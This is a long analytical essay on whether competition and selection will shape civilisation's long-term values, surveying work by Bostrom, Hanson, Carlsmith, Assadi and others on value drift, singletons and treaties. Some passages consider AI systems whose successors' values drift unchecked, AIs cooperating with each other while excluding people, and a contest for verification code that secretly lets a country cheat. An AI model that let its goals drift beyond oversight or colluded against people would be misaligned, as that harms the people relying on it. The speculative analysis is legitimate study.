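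They think the world's values might also stabilise by default, with less deliberate effort, if there were no major technologies left to invent, people stopped dying of old age and anyone could easily give an AI any lasting goal. A fourth condition is that AI systems be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals, which is close to what Christiano assumes when he says that selection need not favour one long-term aim over another.

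They make claims about what would be possible and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They think the arguments about storing information and about a dominant institution defending itself are solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep the right motives. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its designers intend, though they think people could solve a simple enough version of the problem with enough time and effort. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

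They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by letting everything stagnate. Over billions or trillions of years, the institution would also have to settle other star systems and might meet a stronger alien civilisation. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

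Dominance also makes the AI problem easier to solve. An institution without rivals can use slow, expensive AI and check it as often as it likes, because it can forbid anyone to build something faster. If it has rivals, the same checks can make it fall behind. For example, if they reduced its growth from 5% a year to 4%, a less careful rival that started at the same size would be about 120 times as large after 500 years, even if the institution's values remained perfectly intact.

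## The case that competition keeps shaping values

### How farming spread

Competition has already changed how nearly everyone lives, since farmers drove out or absorbed most foragers. Assadi adds that the winners often lived worse, citing studies that found more malnutrition and disease among early farmers. He argues that farming wasn't really "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", as the writer Jared Diamond called it, because nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to agree across whole continents to keep foraging.

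Suppose a valley gives 100 foragers 2,500 calories a day each, and farming the same land yields ten times as much food. The first farmers eat very well, but their numbers grow until 1,250 people live on 2,000 calories a day each. They are hungrier than the foragers in the next valley but outnumber them by more than twelve to one, so they would probably win a fight over land. They can't easily go back to foraging, because the valley would then feed only 100 of them.

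Assadi cautiously calls competition between communities "at least a plausible interpretation" of the research on how farming spread. His claim that most people would not have chosen farming is also a guess. Skeletons can show that farmers ate badly, but not whether they would have given up large families or permanent houses to eat better. In the valley, the first generation gained, so each step could have been a sensible choice even if nobody would have chosen the result. A forager and a farmer might also ultimately want the same things, such as healthy children and the respect of their neighbours. Farming is therefore fairly good evidence that competition can spread an unhealthy way of life, but much weaker evidence that it changes people's ultimate goals.

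Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition produces it and almost no one would have chosen it. The halt in technology that he thinks would let selection regain its strength could lead to such a future. Competition could also lead there by changing what agents want. For example, digital minds might evolve to be better workers by coming to enjoy work more or fear failure more. Ending the competition later wouldn't undo this, because the agents who then chose the future would already have the new values.

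### What loyal successors cost

Agents can keep their successors loyal by testing them, inspecting them and approving new designs slowly, but this uses resources. An agent that would accept many kinds of successor can skip most of these checks and grow faster. Selection would then favour agents that don't much care what their successors want.

Suppose lax agents grow by 2% a period, while strict agents, which pay for checks, grow by 1.9%. They start with equal resources.

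| Periods | Lax agents' resources relative to strict agents' | Total growth of lax agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 times | 400 million-fold |
| 5,000 | 135 times | 10⁴³-fold |
| 10,000 | 18,000 times | 10⁸⁶-fold |

If growth used up matter at the same rate, it would have to stop before reaching the bottom row. After 5,000 periods, a machine that started at one kilogram would be heavier than our galaxy, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The gap could reach a few hundred at most by the time growth stopped. But that would already leave the strict agents with less than 1% of all resources, and the gap could keep widening if agents went on replacing one another after growth ended.

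The table also assumes that checks always use the same share of an agent's resources. That share might shrink, because an agent that has tested one design thoroughly can make a trillion copies of it. If the strict agents ran checks only during the first 1,000 periods, the gap would stay at 2.7 from then on.

New designs could put cautious agents further behind. Suppose someone invents a kind of mind that raises growth from 2% to 3%. Lax agents adopt it at once, while strict agents first spend 100 periods checking that it shares their values. The delay puts strict agents behind by a factor of about 2.7, the same amount they would lose over 1,000 periods of ordinary checks. Competitive pressure would therefore be strongest while agents were still discovering new technology or settling new territory.

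Distance makes checks harder too. In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that an AI could exchange only a few messages with a probe it had sent billions of light years away. If it expected the probe's values to change on the way, it would have little reason to send it. An agent that didn't mind the change would send one anyway, so its successors would get the distant galaxies. Similarly, Britain lost control of its American colonies, but their success still spread its language and many of its laws.

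Lax agents can also lose their advantage by producing strict successors. If more than about one in a thousand of their successors turned out strict each period, the number of lax agents would grow more slowly than the number of strict ones, even though lax checks use fewer resources. Selection might therefore end up favoring agents that check their successors somewhat, but not enough to keep every value unchanged. Among human societies, strict ones don't clearly outcompete the rest. The governments that police opinion most heavily are not the most powerful today, though they differ from other governments in too many ways for this to be good evidence.

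### Descendants who want descendants

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply want more descendants. People today have a mix of habits and desires that used to produce children, such as wanting sex and wanting to care for babies. These work badly when conditions change. Contraception, for example, lets people satisfy their desire for sex without having children. Someone who simply wanted descendants could work out how to have them in new situations, so Hanson thinks this value will spread.

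Today's behaviour is a poor guide to where this process would end. Bostrom (2004) observes in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and most men don't. Wealth has grown faster than population for two centuries, and our desires haven't adapted to this. Assadi warns that this period may be brief. If a fixed stock of resources can support only so much wealth, population growth could eventually push people back towards subsistence, leaving little to spend on anything but survival.

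Bostrom cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, in which women had nine children on average. If 1,000 people and their descendants had children at this rate, and all the children survived, the descendants would outnumber everyone now alive within eleven generations. But nearly all the children would have to stay in the community and want large families.

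Minds that run on computers could meet these conditions more easily, because an exact copy has the same desires as the original and needs no childhood. Settling space wouldn't make room for them all. If a civilisation expands in every direction at a constant speed, the space it occupies grows eightfold between year 1,000 and year 2,000, while a population that grows 1% a year becomes about 21,000 times as large.

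Hanson says the prediction holds in many kinds of society. If a government decides who may reproduce, selection favours people who win its approval. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their rules, it favours people who please mobs. Selection works against altruism toward civilisation as a whole, as in the example of the public-spirited baker. If building a useful bridge leads someone to have fewer children, there will be fewer people like her to build bridges later.

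A far-sighted family that wants to build cathedrals can keep up with a family that wants only descendants until it starts building. Then it falls behind, because the other family still spends all its money on having descendants. Hanson's prediction therefore depends less on whether agents can plan than on whether it ever becomes safe to stop competing. He accepts that reproduction might also happen to serve other values under some stable arrangement, but he doubts that anyone could maintain one for long.

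### The race to settle space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson worked out who would end up at the front of an expansion into space. Colonists settle a star, build up resources and send out small ships, or seeds, to found new colonies. If a colony launches N seeds, and A seeds have to set out for one to survive the journey, then the average number of new colonies it founds is

G = N / A

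At the very front, unsettled stars are plentiful, so only the hazards of the journey limit how many seeds succeed. Colonies there have to maintain their numbers, so G must be at least one. Among those that do, selection favours the ones with the highest average speed, counting both the flight and the time spent growing before the next launch.

Suppose stars are 10 light years apart, seeds take 20 years to travel between them, and one seed in 250 survives. Patient colonists grow for ten years and launch 1,000 seeds, which produce four new colonies on average. Hasty colonists grow for eight years and launch 250 seeds, which produce one. The hasty colonists move on every 28 years instead of every 30, so after 3,000 years they are about 1,070 light years from home, while the patient ones are 1,000 light years away. The hasty colonists reach every new star first, even though they waste most of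 their opportunity to grow.

This is why Hanson concludes that, at the front, only one of a colony's seeds survives on average. If more did, some colonists could leave a little earlier with fewer seeds and still pull ahead. He expects most of the territory behind the front to have few colonists and many unused resources, and any stragglers to be in a hurry to catch up.

The result holds only if colonists' values differ or can change, colonies are free to act on those values, and the process lasts long enough for the fastest type to win. It also assumes that nobody enforces property rights over unsettled stars, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. It also depends on distance, since Shulman's limit on how far anyone can travel would end the race early.

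### A rich world with nobody in it

Bostrom describes two ways competition could eliminate most of what people value, even as technology improves and wealth grows. Both start from uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software.

In Nick Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, uploaded people can buy abilities more cheaply than they can maintain them. They rent one program to do arithmetic, another to choose their words and eventually another to manage their lives. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves enjoy it, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. In the end there may be vast networks of specialised programs and nobody conscious to benefit from them.

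In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, workers remain conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Music, games and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom does not claim that either will happen. The outsourcing scenario requires specialised programs to work better when people combine them freely than when they belong to one mind, and he accepts that this may be false. A program for arithmetic might have to fit a particular program for language, and the best combination might look much like a human mind. It also matters whether a mind can be highly capable without being conscious, which nobody knows.

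Some pleasures might survive because they signal hidden qualities, as a peacock's tail signals health. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough to preserve them. Professional lenders already judge borrowers more by their bank statements than by their expensive watches, and advanced minds might let auditors inspect them directly. Signaling can also take forms that few people would want to preserve, such as the public destruction of great quantities of their own wealth by rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest.

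A community could lose this kind of competition without dying out. Suppose it keeps its 1,000 stars and lives happily forever while others settle a billion more. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the others use up resources that could have supported more good lives. The community might disagree, since its members are no worse off. Whether a shrinking share is a tragedy depends on how much one cares about good lives that are never lived.

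People who value such lives might seem able to protect them by paying for them. Bostrom gives three reasons why this could fail:

- Stronger agents might rob them, or influence governments to pass laws against their interests.
- Their own values, or their children's, might change.
- Each might leave the cost to others. If a million people would each gladly pay $50 to preserve a way of life, any one of them can keep her money and barely affect the outcome. If they all reason like this, nobody pays.

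### Rivals whose methods nobody wants to copy

Strategy-stealing was supposed to protect good values by letting agents copy whatever works, but Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk that some methods are useless to anyone who has something to protect. He distinguishes this problem from ordinary waste. In an arms race, two countries may each spend 10% of their income on weapons when both would prefer to spend 2%. Both would gain from an agreement to spend less, but an agreement can't help if one side likes the waste.

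His main example is agents with what he calls locust-like values, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose these locusts can reach the next galaxy 1% sooner by burning the one they are in. A group that wants to fill galaxies with happy people could copy them, but it would destroy the galaxies it wanted to fill. Even a group that wants paperclips has a reason to agree not to burn galaxies, while the locusts have none.

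Distance limits the damage here as well. If settlers burned everything for the first 90% of the way to the edge of the reachable region, they would still have about 27% of its volume, because most of a sphere's volume lies near its surface.

Values can handicap an agent in other ways. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than one that doesn't. If the most effective way to organise labour involves great suffering, an agent that cares about suffering can adopt it only by causing the suffering it wants to prevent. Caution takes time, so an agent that never asks whether its plan is wrong can start sooner, even if it would regret the plan on reflection. Carlsmith also mentions agents that save money by not guarding against value drift, which is the advantage the lax agents have.

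He thinks these pressures could gradually produce locust-like values even if nobody started with them. Suppose the managers of a fund need power to pay for a hospital. Those who begin to enjoy power for itself find it easier to keep reinvesting, so they later control more of the money. After enough generations, the hospital may remain a goal only in the fund's charter.

A world of locusts might still have some value. Carlsmith expects locusts to be highly intelligent, because they would need to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that understands itself and its surroundings is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might also be as varied as an ecosystem rather than a mass of identical machines. He is less sure that they would feel pleasure, and he isn't convinced that efficient designs are automatically beautiful, since missiles aren't very beautiful. He still thinks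 unrestrained competition could plausibly be really bad, and that this is reason enough that people should not simply let it happen.

### Patient people with bad aims

Christiano hoped that selection for patience would leave the future to people whose values he could mostly accept. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing future suffering, published a paper titled *Should we expect the future to be good*, which points out that fanatics can be patient too, since a movement that wants its religion or race to rule for a thousand years cares a lot about the future.

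The paper illustrates this with the replicator equation. People with good long-term values start at 1% of the population and grow at a rate of 1.5 per unit of time. Fanatics start at 0.2% and grow at 1.8. The rest care only about the near future and grow at 1. The share with good values rises to just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising. Fanatics already outnumber people with good values after about five and a half units of time.

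These rates are only illustrative, and the paper notes that no fanatical movement is likely to stay ahead for so long. It argues that people with good long-term values may form more accurate beliefs and cooperate better, but that fanatics recruit well when people are afraid and are more willing to seize power or silence opponents. The paper concludes that nobody should be confident about which group will have more influence.

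The paper also questions whether people who care about the far future will outdo those who don't. The more someone worries about distant consequences, the more she may hesitate to take drastic action, because she knows her plan or even her values could be wrong. People with short horizons can still have lasting effects. The paper's example is Donald Trump's first-term decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

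This objection seems weaker, because Christiano's argument concerns whose aims the future will serve, not who changes it. A king who cuts down a forest to pay for a feast may affect his country for centuries, but this gives him no further power to pursue his aims. The point about hesitation is stronger, since someone who waits to be sure may find that others have already taken what she needed. Fanatics are the bigger problem for Christiano's optimism, because they could win by being patient, as his argument predicts.

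### Can competition produce kindness?

Competition also shaped the values of the people who worry about it. Millidge argues that affection, play and anger at cheats evolved because they helped our ancestors survive, often by helping them cooperate. Groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't. He describes many values as shortcuts. For example, someone who believes that stealing is wrong doesn't have to calculate the chance of getting caught every time she passes a shop.

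He also doubts that hard competition makes everyone the same. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no single species has driven out all the others. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising in ways to beat it. An organism also has limited energy, so it can't be the best at everything.

Repeated dealings show how competition can reward cooperation. Suppose two agents can each pay $1 to give the other $3, and each stops giving if the other ever does. If they both keep giving, each gains $2 a round. An agent who keeps her dollar gains $3 once and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another round is always w, giving is worth more when

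2 / (1 − w) > 3

which means that w has to be above one third. Good memories and fast communication would help AI systems cooperate in this way. But Millidge thinks recognisable values also need other conditions, which AI could remove.

| Condition | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power | One system becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Both sides can gain from trade | Each system wants only one thing, which leaves less to trade |
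| Cheating is possible but costly | Systems can read each other's minds, so values that discourage cheating have no use |
| Agents remain separate | Systems merge their goals instead of cooperating |
| Agents have limited computing power | Systems can calculate exactly when betrayal pays, so they don't need moral rules |

Several commenters on the talk objected that useful cooperation isn't the same as friendship. In the example, an agent that cares only about money will give $1 only as long as this pays, while a friend might keep giving after that. People evolved some desires that last after they stop being useful, but an AI that can plan may not need them.

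Another objection is that AI systems might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Suppose a person can return only 50 cents for every dollar an AI gives her. The AI would lose 50 cents on each dollar even if she always reciprocated, so the prospect of future dealings gives it no reason to help her. Human treatment of other animals suggests that creatures that cooperate with their equals can still be ruthless towards weaker ones.

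Bostrom gives a different reason to distrust evolution's past success. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to ask how evolution usually turns out would still live on one of the others. The success of life on Earth is therefore weak evidence that evolution generally produces intelligent life. The argument applies less well to kindness, since unkind creatures could presumably ask the same question. Even so, we can't tell from one species how often competition produces human values.

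In reply to his critics, Millidge agreed that competition doesn't always produce goodness. He claimed only that it can, and that in our case it did. He added that competition may often produce cooperation, but that this cooperation might not include people or resemble the values they care about.

### When the pressure could stop

Competition affects values only while some agents can still gain at the expense of others. Once every reachable galaxy has an owner, nobody can grow by claiming empty space. If owners can also defend what they hold, an agent that spends everything on happiness keeps its territory as securely as one that only seeks to expand.

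Assadi gives the Andaman Islands as a possible small-scale example. The islanders could keep foraging because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Space might protect its inhabitants in a similar way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will completely cut groups of galaxies off from one another.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated about an 80% chance that defence would beat attack in space, and guessed that leaving locusts free would lose around 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith had already expressed surprise at how confident people are about how space wars would go, since nobody has fought one. Strong defence would also protect only what an agent has already claimed, so reaching new galaxies first would still be an advantage.

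Bargaining could help where defence is weak. Suppose a war between two civilisations would destroy a fifth of their territory and each has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% of the original territory if they fight, so both would do better with a treaty that gives each of them half. Even a locust would do better with the treaty, provided it wants territory rather than war. Carlsmith imagines locusts that love building weapons, and these would be harder to satisfy.

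The sides in such a war might not divide by values. Bostrom suggests that agents who care about art and friendship might join an alliance with agents who don't, in return for permanent protection. If their side won, they could survive despite being less efficient. This requires promises that nobody can later break, and minds that others can inspect may find such promises much easier to make.

Without them, a treaty may not last. If the locust's military strength grew 1% a year faster than its neighbour's, it would be about 2.7 times as strong after a century. If its chance of winning depended on its share of their combined strength, it could then expect about 58% of the territory from a war, but the treaty gives it only half.

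## Ending competition through central control or agreement

A treaty won't last if one side can break it as soon as that side grows stronger, so the parties may want someone with the power to enforce it. Bostrom goes further and argues that if competition would otherwise lead to outcomes like his two scenarios, in which minds lose either consciousness or everything they enjoy, only control over the whole population of agents could prevent them.

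### Why local control would fail

One option is to stop harmful types of agents from arising. But even perfectly copied minds can change unpredictably as they learn and borrow abilities from one another, so preventing harmful types might require a society that never changes. It would also be too late, because some people alive today would gladly give up their leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could.

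Bostrom therefore prefers to change which types grow fastest. A government could ban the most competitive ways of life, but the country would lose whatever those ways of life produce. He thinks taxes and subsidies would be more efficient. Suppose workaholics own 80% of a country's wealth and increase their wealth by 3% a year. People who make time for music and friends own the other 20% and increase theirs by 2%. A yearly tax of 0.2% on the workaholics' wealth would pay for a subsidy of 0.8% on everyone else's. Both groups' wealth would then grow by 2.8% a year, so their shares would stay at 80% and 20%.

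Now suppose the country has an equally rich neighbour where everyone is a workaholic. The neighbour grows by 3% a year, so it is about 7 times as rich as the country after 1,000 years and about 130 times as rich after 2,500. The tax ended selection between citizens but not between countries. The country's leaders might foresee this and abolish the tax long before the country fell far behind. A singleton could keep the tax indefinitely, because it would have no neighbour.

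The argument applies only to values that slow growth. If music made people work better, each country would have its own reason to support it.

### What a singleton has to do

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its territory, such as taxes and the allocation of land. A government that ruled all of Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies on Mars could challenge it.

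A singleton also need not be a government. It could be a stable alliance, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise leaves people alone. It could even be a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Suppose following the code costs someone 3 units a year, and favours from other followers would be worth 10 units if everyone followed it. If a share x of people follow it, joining pays when

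10x > 3

so once more than 30% have joined, everyone else has a reason to join too. This works only if people can tell who is really following the code.

Settling other stars would make control harder, because orders could take years to arrive. Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including one requiring their descendants to have the same desire. The checks on descendants would have to improve over time. If the risk of a successful defection stayed at 1% per thousand years, the singleton would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a million years. If the risk started at 1% and halved every thousand years, the singleton would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. A singleton could also delay settling space until its checks were good enough, since only aliens could get there first.

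### World government

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which might be enough to prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and a strong advantage for defence.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that help people compete but almost nobody wants to spread. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* gives space as an example. A government could assign and tax property there, so that territory didn't simply go to whoever sacrificed most to reach it first.

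States might create such a government voluntarily. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use nuclear power and can withhold that help from those that seek weapons, but it can't use force. If global bodies gained the power to enforce their decisions directly, they would become a government. Hanson suggests that national elites may merge into one world elite that governs in practice. Assadi has come to doubt that elites are steadily merging, because Europe's ruling families were already closely related before the First World War.

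Competition could also end if one country grew rich enough to conquer the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% with the Industrial Revolution, and Assadi imagines a similar leap taking a country from 15% to 95%. But growth might speed up in several countries at about the same time, and wealth doesn't always bring the power to conquer. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it aims at Seoul mean that an attacker would risk very heavy losses. A rich country might be able to conquer the world only if it also learned to block missiles.

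Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves into ever larger groups, from bands to nation states and international bodies. Assadi counters that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The trend may also stop short of a world government, because many small states merged or expanded out of fear of other states, and a world government would have no outside enemy to hold it together. Even if one lasted a million years before breaking up, competition could still shape most of the future.

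### Agreement between separate powers

People sometimes manage shared resources without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, worked out a system to prevent overfishing, which the economist Elinor Ostrom later described. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one place a day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. Anyone who cheated had to fish in someone else's place, and that person had good reason to notice and object.

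Countries have also agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An agreement to restrain competition over the very long run would be harder to keep, because breaking it could bring enormous gains and the violator might hide the breach in a laboratory or a computer.

Assadi takes two of the main obstacles from the political scientist James Fearon's work on why wars happen. The first is that each side knows things the other doesn't. The United States might want to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive an attack, but showing inspectors where the weapons are would make the weapons easier to destroy. New methods of encryption might let it prove that they could survive without revealing their locations.

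The second obstacle is commitment. If two countries divide disputed land according to their chances of winning a war, the one that gets more land grows stronger and may soon ask for the rest. The other can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

One remedy is for each side to give a deposit to a third party, which keeps it if that side breaks the agreement. A country that would gain $50 billion by cheating has no financial reason to cheat if it has deposited $80 billion. But if the gain grows by 3% a year and the deposit doesn't grow, the gain will exceed the deposit after 16 years. Both countries also have to trust whoever holds the money. A similar arrangement worked on a smaller scale after the Iranian Revolution, when the United States and Iran set up a joint body to settle claims and paid them from frozen Iranian assets. Assadi believes it settled more than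 90% of them.

Rivals might instead build a machine together to enforce their agreement. A 2015 programming contest shows how this could go wrong. Contestants had to write code that appeared, even to expert readers, to check whether a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads, but secretly let the country cheat. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead.

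AI systems might keep agreements more easily if they could show each other their code and alter themselves so that they couldn't break a promise. Assadi isn't convinced, because the workings of today's AI systems are hard to read, and future ones might be no easier for their rivals, or even themselves, to understand. Technology could also improve deception faster than it improves honesty.

Greater wealth could make fights less attractive. Someone with $1,000 might risk her life to get another $1,000, but someone with $1 billion would gain much less from a second billion and has a comfortable life to lose. This depends on people caring less about each extra dollar as they get richer. Competition could undermine it by favouring agents whose desire for wealth doesn't fade.

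### Defence without agreement

If nobody can successfully attack anyone else, people don't need to agree and can ignore what their neighbours do, as the Andaman Islanders once could. In Assadi's extreme example, every state has a bomb that could destroy the world, so none dares to interfere with the others. One state could then fill itself with minds built only to compete, while another kept its old way of life.

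Space may not be so safe, because attackers might send very fast projectiles from any direction. Their victims might not know whom to punish, so threats of revenge would deter few attackers. Assadi has no firm view on whether attackers or defenders would win.

Agents with safe borders could still compete for unclaimed territory. Even if nobody fought, the agents most obsessed with claiming stars could end up with most of them, unless others were as patient as Shulman's colonists. Competition could also continue as before within each protected territory.

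### A lower bound on an unchosen future

Assadi uses the three conditions to estimate how likely an evolutionary future is. He assumes that such a future is inevitable if all three are missing. Its probability then can't be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

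Suppose, purely for illustration, that these chances are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. Then

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25

This is a lower bound because a world government, an agreement or strong defence could exist and still fail. With these invented figures, at least one exists about 75% of the time. If competition shaped the future anyway in 30% of those cases, the total would rise to about 48%.

The calculation also assumes that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI. A 20% chance of either outcome occurring would lower the estimate from 25% to 20%.

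On the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi was asked for his own figures and got a lower bound of about 10%. He puts little weight on the exact number and cares more about how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the danger. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be below about 22% for the bound to fall below 1%.

The weakest part of the calculation may be the claim that an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three conditions. Assadi himself thinks rapid technological change is keeping selection weak today, and something else might keep it weak for much longer. If an evolutionary future followed only half the time when all three were missing, the calculation with the invented figures would produce a probability of about 13%.

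The chances also depend on one another. If attack were much easier than defence, some country would be more likely to conquer the rest, so the absence of a world government would be some evidence that defence is strong. Ignoring this would probably make the third figure too high.

### Competition inside a central authority

Ministries, factions and officials within a singleton still compete with one another, even though the singleton itself has no rivals. Suppose 10% of new officials care more about their careers than about the constitution, and this makes them twice as likely as the others to win each promotion. After five rounds of promotion, they would hold 78% of the top posts. If they then chose recruits like themselves, a larger share of the next generation would put their careers first from the start.

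The singleton could fill its top posts by lottery, but someone has to run the lottery honestly. Ostrom made the related point that even if a government can make its citizens keep their promises, we still have to explain what makes the government keep its own.

A group under central control might have less internal conflict if its members were more alike. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, compares states with living bodies. Conflicts between people partly determine what a state does, whereas the cells of a body mostly follow instructions in the DNA they share. Even a body may have some internal competition, for example between nerve cells forming connections.

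Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection could produce a software version of such a body. These superorganisms are groups of related emulations (uploaded brains) ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a LessWrong summary, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala attribute most of the superorganisms' advantage to how easily people could copy emulations and preserve those with useful traits.

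Self-sacrifice could spread among copies because it can make their group more productive. Suppose a tired copy can do 100 more units of work, but a fresh copy on the same computer could do 110. A group whose tired members shut themselves down to make room for fresh copies gets 10% more work from its computers than a group whose members refuse. The copy that shuts down loses everything, but its type grows faster, much as genes for helping relatives can spread.

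Shulman thinks superorganisms could help solve global coordination problems but could also increase the risk that human values are overridden. A group that can trust all its members to obey could enforce a treaty, or it could pursue an aim that nobody outside it shares. If several such groups competed before one of them became a singleton, competition would already have helped shape the winner's values. The winner's members would also become less alike as they had different experiences.

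Ending competition may not require perfect unity. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that a galactic federation could tolerate rebels who were too few or too weak to threaten it. But they would have to stay that way. If rebels began with 0.1% of the federation's resources and grew 1% a year faster than everyone else, they would have half of all resources after about 700 years. Rebels who left in ships at nearly the speed of light would be even harder to control, because pursuers who set out later at the same speed would never catch them.

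A singleton would probably move much of the competition inside itself rather than end it. That could still be an improvement, because the singleton could decide what the competition rewards. For example, companies could compete for customers without gaining the right to rewrite tax law. The arrangement becomes dangerous when success in the competition also brings power over its rules.

### Tyranny and decay

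A bad government does more harm if it is the only one. Today, according to Bostrom, other countries can limit the damage by overtaking a badly run state, invading it, taking in people who leave, passing on new technology and showing its citizens that life could be better. None of this would happen under a bad singleton.

These limits can matter more than how often governments become tyrannies. Suppose a good government lasts 1,000 years on average before it becomes a tyranny. If pressure and example from abroad end tyrannies after 50 years on average, people live under tyranny about 5% of the time. If tyrannies last 5,000 years on average without that pressure, the figure is about 83%. If they never end, everyone will eventually live under one.

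Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, expects a global totalitarian state to be unusually stable. Assadi attributes the Soviet Union's collapse partly to its leaders seeing that other countries were doing better. Rulers of the whole world would have no other countries to compare theirs with. They could also let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them stay in power, because forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous.

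According to Assadi, Hanson objects that a world government might rot. Living things age, and legal systems, software and firms also seem to get worse over time. Competition normally replaces a firm that has stopped working well, but nothing would replace a world government. Assadi says Hanson is optimistic about a competitive future largely because he thinks the alternative would be bad.

Rot and lasting tyranny are somewhat different dangers. If rot eventually destroyed the government, tyranny would end and competition would return, perhaps after centuries of misery. Caplan's state could last much longer, because stagnation keeps it stable. A world government might survive a great deal of decay because it would have no rivals to take advantage of its weakness.

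Bostrom replies that not every singleton would have the faults of a large bureaucracy. A singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within it, and one run by a machine could use artificial evolution to create variety. Regions could try different schools or laws and copy whatever worked, and the singleton could stop successful regions from conquering the others.

Letting regions experiment with different rules answers much of the worry about stagnation, but it requires a singleton that wants to preserve variety and can tell useful experiments from threats. A singleton that became a tyranny would have reasons to suppress a region that was doing better under different rules, and it could end the experiments just when people needed an example of something better.

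A well-meaning singleton could also make a permanent mistake, as one founded in 1750 by people who saw nothing wrong with slavery might have. The risk is greatest if the founders choose the singleton's aims before people have had time for moral reflection. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would reduce some risks and increase others, including the risk of permanent oppression everywhere. He leaves open what people should do about it now.

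Trying to impose central control by force could cause a disastrous war. Assadi would rather help countries cooperate, for example through deposits that secure treaties or reliable lie detectors for their leaders. This would reduce the risk of war even if it did nothing about evolution. He also warns that efforts to prevent an evolutionary future may achieve little, since the danger is greatest if deliberate decisions have little influence on history.

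How much risk is worth taking to avoid an evolutionary future depends on how bad that future would be. Assadi guesses that it would be better than nothing, but that people should try to do better if they can avoid extreme risks. Evolution's record so far offers some evidence about how good such a future would be, but people disagree about whether animals have experienced more happiness than suffering.

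### Suffering without competition

Tomasik thinks Darwinian competition is ultimately responsible for all the world's suffering, but he doubts that ending that competition on a large scale would end suffering. Pain evolved because it teaches animals to avoid things that harm them. A singleton might still build minds that learn from something like pain because this works well.

It might also run detailed simulations of evolution for research or entertainment. If the simulated animals could suffer, a thousand copies of Earth's history would contain a thousand times as much suffering as the original, even if no societies outside the simulations competed.

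Tomasik is still more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition. Less conflict would leave more room for exchanges that benefit everyone. Minds that didn't have to outdo rivals might not need to learn as fast as possible, so their designers could choose gentler methods.

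## Whether argument would then shape values

A ruler without rivals has time to think about what she values, but nothing makes her do it. Suppose a queen controls the whole world and believes that it exists to honour her ancestors. She could spend a century reconsidering this belief without losing any territory, or she could spend it covering the planets with statues. She would no longer risk losing to a competitor because she held a mistaken value or refused to examine one.

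A surprising number of people who read early drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* expected a good outcome even under a global dictator, because he would work out what was truly valuable and then want it. The essay gives reasons to doubt this. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. A dictator could use a superintelligent adviser in the same way. He might also hear the better argument and ignore it. For example, someone convinced by years of ethical reflection that their partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's would probably still buy their partner a birthday present.

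Great wealth might make a ruler more generous, since he would run out of things to buy for himself. The evidence from today's rich is weak but discouraging. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

### The long reflection

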